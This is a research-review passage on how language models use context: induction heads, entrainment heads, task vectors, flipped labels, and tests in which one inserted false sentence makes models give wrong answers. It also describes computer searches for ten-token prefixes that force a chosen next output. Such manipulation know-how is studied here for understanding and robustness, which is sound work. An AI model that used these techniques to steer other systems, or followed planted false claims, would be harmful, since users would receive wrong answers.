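Researchers can describe exactly what some heads do. The first Harry Potter novel opens with a paragraph about the Dursleys, whose name splits into the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". After the name has appeared once, a model should be able to complete it the next time "Durs" appears. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads in different layers that does this. The first head copies information about each token into the vector of the token after it, so the vector for "leys" also records that "urs" came before. When "urs" appears again, the second head's query matches the key of any token that followed "urs" earlier. The second head therefore gives most of its weight to "leys" and raises that token's logit. Olsson and colleagues call it an induction head.

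The mechanism works even for random tokens, and a single earlier occurrence can be enough. It also causes mistakes. In the same paragraph, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before the first "Mrs Potter", and models got worse at predicting "Potter" there after they formed induction heads.

Olsson and colleagues suggest that these heads may produce most in-context learning, because some of them match similar tokens as well as identical ones. Their evidence comes mainly from watching models during training. They measured loss, the negative log probability of the actual next token, and took the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token as the gain from context. Early in training, this gain jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same short period. One-layer models, which cannot have a pair of heads in different layers, showed neither change. When the researchers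 altered the architecture so that one layer was enough to form induction heads, one-layer models started to gain from context too.

In small models, removing the induction heads after training eliminated most of the gain from context. The researchers did not run this test on their larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. For those models, the evidence is mostly that induction heads form at about the same time as the model gets better at using context. Both changes could have a shared cause, such as the network learning to combine layers in general.

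### Why attention weight does not prove influence

Because a head's attention weights sum to 1, inserted text always takes weight away from the rest of the context. Suppose an instruction has 60% of a head's weight and someone adds a phrase that matches the query equally well. The instruction's share falls to 37.5%, but the weights alone can't establish that the phrase has displaced the instruction.

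For each token, a head passes on the value multiplied by the attention weight, so a token with a large weight and a tiny value contributes little. Some models include an extra slot with no value, which absorbs unneeded weight. A head can also lower the logit of the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that do this in models with more than 16 layers, attending to the same token an induction head would. Later layers may also not use what a head has found. When Gollapudi and colleagues gave their model 5,000 documents, at least one head in the decisive layer scored the right document highest for 33% of the questions, but the model named the right document for only 18.8%.

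To show that a head causes an effect, researchers have to change or remove it and see whether the output changes.

### The heads behind contextual entrainment

Niu and colleagues did this for contextual entrainment, their term for a model's tendency to give a token a higher logit merely because it appeared in the context. Unlike an induction head, which needs the current token to have occurred before, entrainment needs no cue. When they put a random word such as "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes, the logit of "Promotion" as an answer went up. They found such rises in all five models they tested. The strength of the effect depends on the kind of text and on model size. Among the models that Kukreja and colleagues compared, larger ones showed a weaker effect for false claims and a stronger effect for random words.

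To find the heads responsible in Llama 3.1 8B, Niu and colleagues attached an on/off switch to each of its 1,024 heads. They then trained the switches by gradient descent and left the model's own parameters alone. The training favoured settings in which the correct answer had a large lead over the distracting token and few heads were off. For questions about capital cities, it switched off 36 heads. On test questions that had played no part in the search, the averages were:

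| | All heads on, no context | All heads on, with context | 36 heads off, no context | 36 heads off, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of correct answer | 19.5 | 20.7 | 19.5 | 21.2 |
| Logit of distracting token | 8.8 | 13.0 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Rank of distracting token | 1,757 | 38 | 1,707 | 1,290 |

The context raised the distracting token's logit by 4.2 in the intact model and by only 0.1 with the 36 heads off. The correct answer ranked first in all four conditions, so these shifts were mostly too small to change the answer. The lead was much smaller for some other kinds of fact. For the colour of the inside of fruits, the correct answer led by about 1 with the context present, and by about 11 after the researchers switched off 56 heads.

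The search found a different set of 30 to 110 heads for each kind of fact, and Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to particular tasks. Switching off the capital-city heads lowered the model's scores on other tests, such as translation and spelling correction, by only 0.2 to 3 points.

*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* repeated the search on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found more overlap. For each model, the researchers collected the heads that at least half of the 16 fact-specific searches had switched off, which came to 2–4% of all heads. Switching off these shared heads cut the average rise in a context sentence's log probability from 2.02 to 1.11 nats per token. Switching off the same number of random heads left it at 2.01, so the drop did not come from general damage to the network.

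The shared heads account for about half of the copying but much less of the drop in accuracy. Adding a true but unhelpful sentence before the question lowered average accuracy from 77.5% to 60.7%, and switching off the shared heads raised it only to 64.5%. In the base version of Gemma 2 9B, the added sentence lowered accuracy from 61.5% to 7.8%, and switching off the heads raised it only to 9.3%.

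### Task vectors

Copying cannot explain how a model picks up a task or a persona from examples, because the right answer to a new question may never have appeared in the context. Hendel, Geva and Globerson found in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023) that models compress such examples into a single vector. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model answers "Yellow". To isolate what the examples contribute, the researchers replaced "Corn" with an unrelated word, "Plum", and saved the vector of the last arrow at a middle layer. They then gave the model only "Corn →" and replaced the arrow's vector at that layer with the saved one.

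Across 18 simple tasks, models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters that were given the saved vector instead of the examples kept 80–90% of the accuracy they reached with the examples in view. With neither, accuracy was 10–20% of that level. The vector also overrode examples that were still in the context. When the examples showed how to put verbs into the past tense but the vector came from a task of adding "-ing", the model added "-ing" 95% of the time. In two other pairs of conflicting tasks, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time. For translation from French, the tokens most closely associated with the vector included "English", which did not appear in the examples.

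Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, identifying a small number of attention heads that carry a compact representation of the task. The sum of these heads' outputs, which they call a function vector, can trigger the task when added to a prompt that looks nothing like the original examples. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that a task vector comes directly from a token's vector, whereas a function vector comes only from heads with a demonstrated causal role. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects heads more simply, by how much their output on examples of a task differs from their average output on ordinary text.

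These vectors are a physical counterpart to the shift in probability between concepts that the Bayesian account describes. A few examples change one vector, and the later layers use it to process the question. Activation steering, which Bigelow and colleagues used on personas, works in a similar way. If this is right, a short text can determine an answer without receiving much attention when the model answers, because it has already set the vector that the later layers use. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples and acts like one representative example.

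Hendel and colleagues studied only tasks with one-token answers, so it is unclear how far their findings extend to complex tasks. They also do not explain how the network forms the vector. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that small models trained from scratch form such vectors only with suitable input formats and enough capacity. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted function vectors from newer models and found them active mainly on certain tokens, such as the colon just before an answer. In the Gemma 3 models, the researchers could not get function vectors to trigger a task without examples.

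### How far ten tokens can move the next token

The studies above used ordinary text or random words, but in *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) looked for the strongest effect a few tokens could have. For Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens, they searched by computer for up to ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make a chosen token the model's most probable continuation. They tested Falcon 7B, Falcon 40B and Llama 7B.

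| Chosen next token | How often ten or fewer tokens were enough |
|---|---|
| The one that actually follows in Wikipedia | at least 97% |
| One of the model's own 75 most probable | at least 85% |
| One drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking | 46% (Falcon 7B) |

These are lower limits, because the search may have missed strings that work. In some cases, four tokens or fewer turned one of the least probable continuations into the most probable. Among the evenly drawn tokens that the search could reach, a low starting rank hardly affected how many added tokens the search needed, so a token's initial probability is a poor guide to how hard it is to produce.

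A string found by such a search is weak evidence of how a typical sentence affects the model. Falcon's vocabulary has about 65,000 tokens, which allows some 10^48 different strings of ten, and a few can have extreme effects even if nearly all the rest do almost nothing. The experiment also covered only one output token after a very short passage. Bhargava and colleagues prove a limit for a single attention layer that suggests longer passages are harder to override. The k added tokens can contribute at most k times a quantity that depends on the layer's parameters and the existing text. That quantity's denominator includes the sum of exponentiated scores over the existing tokens, so a longer text generally lowers the limit.

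### Why training produces this machinery

Language models learn by reducing their loss on text, and using the context reduces it a great deal. Words in real documents come in bursts. A rare surname might make up one word in ten million across all text but one in a hundred in a novel about that family. A model that ignored the earlier pages would incur about 11.5 nats of extra loss each time the name came up. Induction heads remove much of this loss, which is why training favours them. The variety of documents matters too. Xie and colleagues' small models failed to learn in context when trained on single-concept text, presumably because there was nothing to infer from a document's opening.

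Olsson and colleagues found that loss fell by about 0.4 nats between the 50th and the 500th token in every model with more than one layer, from tiny ones up to 13 billion parameters. A drop of that size makes the actual next token about 1.5 times as probable on average. The larger models predicted better throughout, but most of their lead arose within the first ten tokens. Even a small model can learn how common each word is, which is all a model can use before it has any text, so this early lead suggests that larger models get more out of the first few words. This is probably partly because they have learned more about which words usually accompany a given name or technical term. Olsson and colleagues add that the later gain may be harder for a large model to achieve because it starts from a lower loss.

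A more capable model isn't necessarily less sensitive to small contexts, partly because training rewards models for drawing strong conclusions from very little text, which usually improves prediction. The loss on each token doesn't depend on whether the context was meant to help.

### How post-training changes the use of context

In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, post-training made answers more robust to added context but had little effect on entrainment, the tendency to repeat that context. When the researchers put various single sentences before factual questions, accuracy fell by an average of 32 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 10 points in the post-trained version. The losses were 26 and 15 points for Gemma 2 9B, and 14 and 5 for Mistral 7B. Yet the rise in the log probability of the added sentence was nearly the same before and after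 post-training, at 2.11 and 2.14 nats per token for Llama. Post-training seems to leave the tendency to repeat context largely intact and mainly reduce how often it determines the answer.

Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026), in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, studied models with 1 to 8 billion parameters through training on example answers, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning. At each stage, they tested which features of a context were associated with the model following it. During training on example answers, all the models became more likely to follow contexts that were short, fluent and similar in wording to the question. This did not make them more accurate overall, and Wangsajaya and colleagues interpret it as a shortcut in which the model relies on how easy a text is to read rather than whether it is relevant.

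The effect of the second stage depended on the training data. In the data for Llama 3.2 1B, preferred and rejected answers were about equally similar in wording to the question, and this stage largely undid the earlier bias. In the data for Llama 3.1 8B, the preferred answers were more similar to the question than the rejected ones, and the bias grew. Reinforcement learning mostly preserved these effects. The pattern was less consistent on a claim-checking test. The results are also correlations across existing contexts, so they do not show that shortening a given passage would make a model follow it. They suggest that the first stage of post-training makes models more likely to use the kind of short, fluent sentences people add to prompts, which often echo the question.

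## Copying, false claims and flipped labels as models grow

Suppose a prompt contains 32 film reviews with flipped labels, "negative" after every favourable review and "positive" after every unfavourable one, followed by a new review to label. A model can rely on what these words meant in training, or it can follow the pattern in the prompt. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) tested how this choice changes as models grow. They found that larger models were more likely to follow the prompt, even though they presumably know the usual meanings better.

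### Flipped and meaningless labels

The experiment used six tasks with two possible labels each, including sentiment, hate speech and whether two questions mean the same thing. Each prompt had 16 examples per label. The researchers flipped a growing share of these labels but scored the answers against the original, correct labels. With every label flipped, a model that is right 80% of the time with correct labels would score 20% if it learned the flipped meaning perfectly, and about 80% if it ignored the examples.

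The models included four sizes of GPT-3, from about 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and three of Google's PaLM, with 8, 62 and 540 billion. When every label was flipped, the accuracy of the small models fell only slightly, but the large models fell far below chance. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it followed the flipped labels on more than three quarters of the questions. The lowest accuracy among the PaLM models was 31%.

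Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with meaningless words, such as "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive. A model can then succeed only by learning from the examples which word goes with which kind of text. This change lowered accuracy much more in small models than in large ones. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters performed at about chance, and only the one with 540 billion did well above it.

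Instruction tuning, a form of post-training on tasks phrased as instructions, helped PaLM models with meaningless labels, by 9.6 points at 8 billion parameters. With flipped labels, though, none of the tuned versions fell below chance. Wei and colleagues conclude that tuning strengthened both the ability to learn a new mapping and the reliance on the usual meaning of words, but strengthened that reliance more.

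The PaLM comparison is the best evidence that size matters, because those models had the same training data. Comparisons within OpenAI's families are weaker, because OpenAI had not disclosed the sizes of several of its models. The other families also suggest that size was not the only cause. Even for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, accuracy with flipped labels fell only to chance. Wei and colleagues count it as a "small" model because of that result, although it is nearly three times the size of the middle PaLM model. Their claim that only large models can follow flipped labels is therefore partly circular.

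Later work mostly supports the trend but disagrees about how large a model has to be. In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Flipped labels again hurt the larger models more, both with and without instruction tuning. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) concludes that models with 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot flip their labels. This conclusion rests on a "semantic override rate", the share of answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is always zero because the two labels always differ.

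The accuracy figures in the same paper suggest that examples can greatly change a small model's answers. The post-trained Llama 3.1 8B labelled 92.5% of film reviews correctly after eight correct examples and 47.4% after eight flipped ones, so it followed the flipped labels slightly more often than not. On sentiment tasks, one flipped example lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40. On the Bayesian account, eight flipped examples had brought the model to about even odds between the correct and flipped labels, and the 32 that Wei and colleagues used might have moved it further towards the flipped ones. In spotting duplicate questions, however, flipped examples raised accuracy from 40.6% with no examples to 71.6%. Examples with wrong labels still show the task and the answer format, which may have helped more than the flipping hurt.

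*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters learned flipped labels on some tasks. These models replace some or all attention with a running summary of the text. Models built on attention still gained the most from additional examples. The ability to follow flipped labels therefore depends on the task and the training as well as on size, and a size threshold found in 2022 models is a poor guide to newer ones.

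### A theory in which larger models take in more noise

Shi and colleagues explain the trend with a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each prompt contains examples, and each example is a list of numbers x, its features, with a label y that is a weighted sum of them. The weights change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer them from the examples. It has one attention layer with one head and no softmax, and its prediction for a new input x* is

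prediction = average over examples of y × (x · Ux*)

The head uses the matrix U, which combines its keys and queries, to score how similar each example is to the new input. It gives more weight to the labels of examples with higher scores. The rank r of U is the number of independent combinations of features the head can use in this comparison. Shi and colleagues treat r as the size of the model.

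Their first theorem gives the best U of a given rank after training on prompts with N examples. It keeps the r directions in which the inputs vary most and drops the rest. Direction i gets the weight

vᵢ = N / [(N + 1)λᵢ + sum of all λ]

where λᵢ is the variance of the inputs in that direction. Take two features with variances 1 and 0.1, and let N = 10:

v₁ = 10 / (11 × 1 + 1.1) ≈ 0.83

v₂ = 10 / (11 × 0.1 + 1.1) ≈ 4.5

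A rank-2 model uses both weights, while a rank-1 model keeps the 0.83 weight and drops the second feature. The weaker feature gets the larger weight because it varies so little that the model can't learn anything from it without amplifying it.

Amplification applies to noise as well. If the labels contain random errors with variance σ², the resulting error in the prediction is proportional to the sum of (λᵢvᵢ)² over the directions the model uses. That sum is 0.68 at rank 1 and 0.89 at rank 2, so the larger model takes in 30% more of the noise. A second theorem gives the total expected squared error. For a prompt with ten examples and a true weight of 1 on each feature that matters, it comes to:

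| Label noise σ² | Only feature 1 matters: rank 1 | Only feature 1 matters: rank 2 | Both matter: rank 1 | Both matter: rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.187 | 0.274 | 0.228 |
| 1 | 0.235 | 0.276 | 0.342 | 0.317 |
| 4 | 0.440 | 0.543 | 0.547 | 0.584 |

When only the first feature matters to the task, the larger model is always worse, and the gap widens as the labels get noisier. It is slightly worse even with perfect labels, because with only ten examples the second feature can match the labels by chance. When both features matter, the larger model is better until the variance of the label noise reaches about 2.2.

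Shi and colleagues reach a similar result for a network with several heads and a nonlinear step, where each label depends on whether two hidden features agree. When only two of eight features are important, the best four-head model uses only those two and takes in half as much noise as the best eight-head model.

Both networks are very far from a real language model. The first has one layer, handles numbers instead of words and omits the softmax that lets a real attention head concentrate its weight on one token. As real models grow, they also get deeper, have more heads and are usually trained on more text, and the rank of one matrix represents none of these changes well.

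A more specific problem is that labels have no prior meaning in this theory. The first network's prediction is proportional to the labels, so reversing the sign of every label reverses the prediction at both rank 1 and rank 2. Small language models, however, largely ignored consistently flipped labels, presumably because they had learned what "positive" means. The theory may explain why random errors in the examples disturb larger models more, but it cannot explain why small models keep to the labels' usual meanings.

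Shi and colleagues also measured attention in Llama 2 after adding an irrelevant sentence to a film review. The 13-billion-parameter version attended mainly to the review, while the 70-billion version attended to both the review and the added sentence. This fits the theory, though attention weights are weak evidence of what influences the answer.

### Scaling laws for copied words

Flipped labels require a model to learn a pattern from several examples. Contextual entrainment, the rise in a token's logit merely because the token appeared in the context, needs only one occurrence. Kukreja and colleagues measured how it changes with size in seven Cerebras-GPT models, a family of base models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They used more than four million pairs of a factual question and an added context, covering 47 kinds of fact and four kinds of context. The distractor is the word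 in the context that competes with the right answer. For the question "The capital of Germany is", the contexts could be:

| Kind of context | Example | Rise in distractor's logit, 111M | Rise in distractor's logit, 13B | Exponent b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | The capital of Germany is Munich. | 9.69 | 2.30 | −0.33 |
| Related | The capital of France is Paris. | 7.06 | 3.90 | −0.13 |
| Irrelevant | Dolphins are mammals. | 3.02 | 4.61 | +0.09 |
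| Random word | Telescope. | 0.82 | 1.97 | +0.22 |

The exponent b comes from fitting a power law, in which the rise equals a constant times Nᵇ for a model with N parameters. A tenfold increase in size multiplies the rise by 10ᵇ, which is about 0.47 for false claims and 1.65 for random words. The 95% confidence intervals exclude zero for all four kinds of context.

Six models from another family, Pythia, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. Their exponents were −0.26 for false claims, −0.09 for related statements, +0.08 for irrelevant ones and +0.16 for random words. Both families were trained on the same dataset, the Pile, so a quirk of that data could still be part of the cause.

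Kukreja and colleagues suggest that as models grow, they get better both at reproducing patterns from the context and at filtering out what conflicts with stored knowledge. A false or related statement engages both abilities, and filtering increasingly outweighs copying. A random word doesn't conflict with stored knowledge, so only the copying grows. This is an interpretation of the trends, and the researchers did not look for separate components behind the two abilities, for example among the attention heads that earlier work had linked to entrainment.

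### What the lead of the right answer shows

These figures have a weakness, because only differences between logits affect probabilities. The safer measure is how much of its lead over the distractor the right answer loses. Kukreja and colleagues report the figures needed for this test. A negative number in the last two columns means that the distractor is ahead:

| Kind of context | Lead lost, 111M | Lead lost, 13B | Lead left, 111M | Lead left, 13B |
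|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | 6.50 | 1.07 | −5.53 | 1.03 |
| Related | 5.71 | 0.55 | −4.09 | 4.37 |
| Irrelevant | 2.97 | 4.44 | 3.33 | 5.96 |
| Random word | 0.73 | 2.18 | 5.54 | 8.24 |

All four trends keep their direction on this measure, and the decline for false claims is steeper, about sixfold instead of fourfold. The false claim also raised the logit of the right answer, which offset about half of the distractor's rise in the largest model but only a third in the smallest.

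The differences are easier to judge as odds. A random word divides the odds of the right answer against that word by about 2 in the smallest model and about 9 (e^2.18) in the largest. For false claims, the factor falls from about 670 to 3.

Larger models respond more strongly to a random word in the context but are less likely to give it as the answer. Without any context, the right answer leads the random word by 6.27 in the smallest model and 10.42 in the largest. That increase is greater than the extra lead the largest model loses when the random word is added. Even with the random word in front, the average lead corresponds to odds of about 250 to 1 in the smallest model and 3,800 to 1 in the largest. "Worse at ignoring irrelevant tokens" therefore describes only the larger models' stronger response to the word.

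With false claims in the context, the smallest model's average odds are about 250 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. Only the 13-billion-parameter model favours the right answer, at about 3 to 1. These figures come from average logits, so they don't show how many individual answers changed.

It is also unclear how far the curves extend. In Cerebras-GPT, the lead lost to false claims fell quickly to 1.11 at 1.3 billion parameters, then only slightly, to 1.07 at 13 billion. In Pythia it kept falling, from 2.16 to 0.77. All these models are small by current standards and none has had post-training, so extending the power laws to commercial models would be a guess.

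### Copying whole sentences and styles

*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* extended the comparison to 20 newer models from four families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. It measured how much more probable a sentence becomes as a reply when that sentence is already in the context. For statements of opinion, the increase in Qwen3 models fell from 3.91 nats per token at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 at 32 billion. This means each token became about 50 times as probable in the smaller model and 28 times as probable in the larger. True factual statements showed the same decline.

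False statements were the exception, with the effect increasing slightly as models grew. The results for single words, which seem to conflict with this, used a different measure. Kukreja and colleagues tested whether "Munich" becomes more likely relative to "Berlin" as the next word, while the sentence measure covers every word of the false statement and compares its probability only with its own earlier value. A larger model may initially give the false sentence a lower probability, which leaves more room for it to rise.

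In larger models, the context also had more effect on sentences that did not appear in it. An opinion statement on one subject raised the log-probability of an opinion statement on the question's subject by 0.06 nats per token in the smallest Qwen3 model and 0.27 in the largest. The paper's interpretation is that larger models copy wording less and pick up topic and style more.

This does not seem to extend to every kind of imitation. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins et al. (2026) found that models adapt strongly to the style of a conversation, often more than people do, but that larger and instruction-tuned models adapt less than smaller and untuned ones.

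### False statements against stored facts

Niu and colleagues found that false statements raise the distractor's logit more than true ones do. Users care about which answer the model gives, and the evidence on that since 2025 covers many more models. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* found that one false sentence about the subject of the question cut the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B from 79.4% to 22.4%. In the post-trained version, accuracy fell from 79.2% to 55.3%.

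*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeats and extends a 2023 experiment by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick. A typical prompt contains the false statement that the capital of Poland is London, followed by a question about Poland's capital. The new version covered 31 public models with up to 32 billion parameters, and tested capitals and five other kinds of fact. Larger models more often gave the answer learned in training rather than the one in the prompt. The rank correlation between model size and the rate of such answers was 0.48 for capitals and about 0.8 for four of the other five kinds of fact.

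Part of this trend arises because some smaller models never learned the right answers, so they could not keep them when shown a false claim. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of a single book in the test, even without a false claim in the prompt. For capitals and official languages, nearly all models above about a billion parameters knew at least 85% of the answers, so most of those tests did set a false claim against an answer the model knew. These two kinds of fact have the weakest correlations, 0.48 and 0.43. Size seems to help a model resist false claims, but less than the pooled figures suggest.

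The wording of the question mattered much more. When a plain question followed the false claim, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 never gave the stored capital. When the prompt instead continued "Of course, the capital of Poland is", or the same for another country, the model gave the stored capital 95% of the time. The 32-billion version went from 2.1% to 95.2%. "Of course" usually introduces something widely known, which may be enough to make the model ignore the false claim.

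In the Pythia family, the largest difference between wordings grew from 22.6 points at 160 million parameters to 89.8 at 12 billion. Some increase was likely because larger models had more stored answers to switch to. Larger models also responded more to the word "not". When the claim became "The capital of Poland is not London", the 12-billion-parameter model chose London over the true capital 42 points less often, while the smallest model's choices hardly changed.

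Repeating the false sentence once made Pythia models of every size choose the false answer 85–97% of the time. Expanding the sentence into a coherent passage of about 120 tokens raised the share of false answers in all 31 models. Putting unrelated prose between the sentence and the question had no consistent effect, with changes ranging from a 64-point rise in one model to a 39-point fall in another.

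Post-training had no consistent effect either. It made Qwen3 models keep the stored answer 12.7 points less often and one version of Mistral's Ministral 3 models 20.9 points more often. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model plain text without the usual chat format and allowed ten tokens for the answer, so the results may not apply to ordinary use of post-trained models.

### Conflict tests on commercial models

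In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five post-trained models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film. When a single false sentence preceded the question, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 98.4% of the time and Claude 99.1%, even though both are far more capable than a 13-billion-parameter base model.

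These results call for caution because the models often did not know the answers. Without the false sentence, accuracy was only 40–62%, so many of the answers they gave up were already wrong. Lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because in a variant where the prompt first quoted the model's own earlier answer, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence for 98.2% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. Llama 4 Maverick followed it for 56.6% of the questions it had answered correctly and 83.0% of those it had answered incorrectly, so its resistance did depend on whether it knew the fact.

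Resistance increased when the model's earlier answer appeared as its own turn in the conversation. The user then wrote that a new source disagreed and gave the false sentence. The share of false answers now depended on how well known the subject was, which Jeripity Venkata measured by Wikipedia page views:

| Model | False answers, least known third | False answers, best known third |
|---|---|---|
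| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 43.4% |

The model's own earlier answer is also part of the context, so some of this resistance could come from copying that answer rather than from knowledge. But quoting the same answer inside the user's message had little effect on GPT-5.5, which suggests that it matters who appears to have given the answer. The comparison is imperfect because only the two-turn version included a statement that a source disagreed.

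The largest effect came from an instruction about which source to trust. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata kept the false sentence the same but told the models either to use only the document or to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. With the first instruction, all five models gave the false answer every time. With the second, the rate was 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for Claude, 12% for Gemini, 51% for Llama and 71% for DeepSeek. The commercial models that had deferred to the document most by default gave the false answer least often under the second instruction, so their deference doesn't seem to come from an inability to recall the fact.

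Jeripity Venkata explains the disagreement between earlier studies by differences in how their false passages were written. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, whereas Jian Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models followed the context about 96% of the time. The first study swapped one name in an existing passage, so other details still fitted the original name. The second used fluent passages written to support the false answer. Fouilhé and colleagues found that coherent passages affected all 31 models they studied, which fits this explanation, but Jeripity Venkata did not test the explanation directly.

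### When a model should defer to a document

A model is often right to follow a document that contradicts its stored knowledge. Fouilhé and colleagues use football's World Cup as an example. A model that learned Argentina are the champions was right until Spain won the 2026 final. If the user supplies a report of that match, the model should name Spain as the champions.

How far a model should trust a document over its own answer depends on how reliable each is. Suppose the model's answer is right 60% of the time, the document is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. If they disagree and one of them is right, the odds in favour of the document are 0.9 × 0.4 to 0.1 × 0.6, or 6 to 1. For a famous fact that the model gets right 99% of the time, the odds are 0.9 × 0.01 to 0.1 × 0.99, or 11 to 1 in favour of the model's answer. It is therefore sensible for a model to follow the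 document on obscure facts and keep its own answer on famous ones. In the two-turn test, four of the five models moved in that direction, though Claude and GPT-5.5 still gave the false answer to about 70% of questions about the best-known subjects.

Facts that change over time are a harder case, because a model can have learned them well and still be out of date. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge (2026)* reports that context influences models least on facts that change or are disputed, and that whether a fact is of this kind predicts resistance to context better than its popularity does. For changing facts, users need nearly the opposite, because that is where a recent document is most useful.

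Jeripity Venkata found no such effect on the 450 questions. Popularity predicted resistance, but the number of edits to a subject's entry in the Wikidata database did not. However, most of those questions were about stable facts about films and books, and edits to an entry are only a rough sign that the fact being asked about has changed.

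## Answers that change when irrelevant text is added

Models change their answers when irrelevant text is added, even though that text gives them no reason to. A false claim would give them some reason, because it might be true as far as the model can tell.

In an early study, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant information to school arithmetic word problems. For example, a question about the price of apples might also mention the shopkeeper's age. Accuracy fell sharply. Sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer helped, as did telling the model to ignore irrelevant information. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) controlled exactly which distractors each problem contained and found that they affected both the model's choice of reasoning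 steps and its arithmetic. Training on problems with strong distractors made models more robust, even on problems unlike the training ones.

Changing a prompt's formatting can affect a model's accuracy even when no sentence is added. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied details such as separators, letter case and spacing in prompts that contained a few worked examples. On some tasks, the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 differed by up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning. How well a format worked for one model only weakly predicted how well it worked for another. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between examples shifted accuracy by up to 30 points.

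These studies mainly measured average accuracy, on which newer models often look steady even when individual answers flip.

### Invented words before exam questions

Zhang and colleagues put strings of invented words, such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa", in front of questions from four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond are multiple-choice tests, and GPQA Diamond covers graduate-level science. Humanity's Last Exam has very hard open questions, and SimpleQA has questions about single facts. The experiment used 190 questions from GPQA Diamond and 500 from each of the others. Eight models answered them with reasoning switched off or, where that was impossible, at its lowest setting.

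For each question i, let Δᵢ be the model's accuracy with the added text minus its accuracy without it. Each accuracy is a share of 20 sampled answers, and those with added text came from ten different strings. Zhang and colleagues then define two measures over N questions:

instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N

worst-tail degradation = −(average of Δᵢ over the 10% of questions with the lowest Δᵢ)

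Suppose that on a ten-question test, accuracy falls from 90% to 30% on one question, rises from 20% to 80% on another, and stays the same on the rest. Average accuracy is unchanged, but instability is 12% and worst-tail degradation is 60%. Because Δᵢ averages over ten strings, a question can count as stable even if some strings raise its accuracy and others lower it. Instability can therefore understate how much any single string matters.

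Chance alone pushes both measures above zero, especially worst-tail degradation, which picks out the unluckiest questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore subtracted a chance level that they had simulated from the answers without added text. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the measured worst-tail degradation was 20.6%, of which chance accounted for 10.6. These are the corrected results for GPQA:

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
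|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | −0.8 | 6.2% | 21.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.3% | −0.9 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.0% | −0.2 | 3.0% | 7.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 54.5% | +0.6 | 6.6% | 22.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3% | 53.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.4% | −2.1 | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6% | 21.5% |

GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks. Across all eight models, average accuracy changed by less than one point in 21 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. Gains and losses can largely cancel, as they did for Grok 4.20 on GPQA. Before the correction for chance, gains added about 5.6 points to its average and losses subtracted about 5.0.

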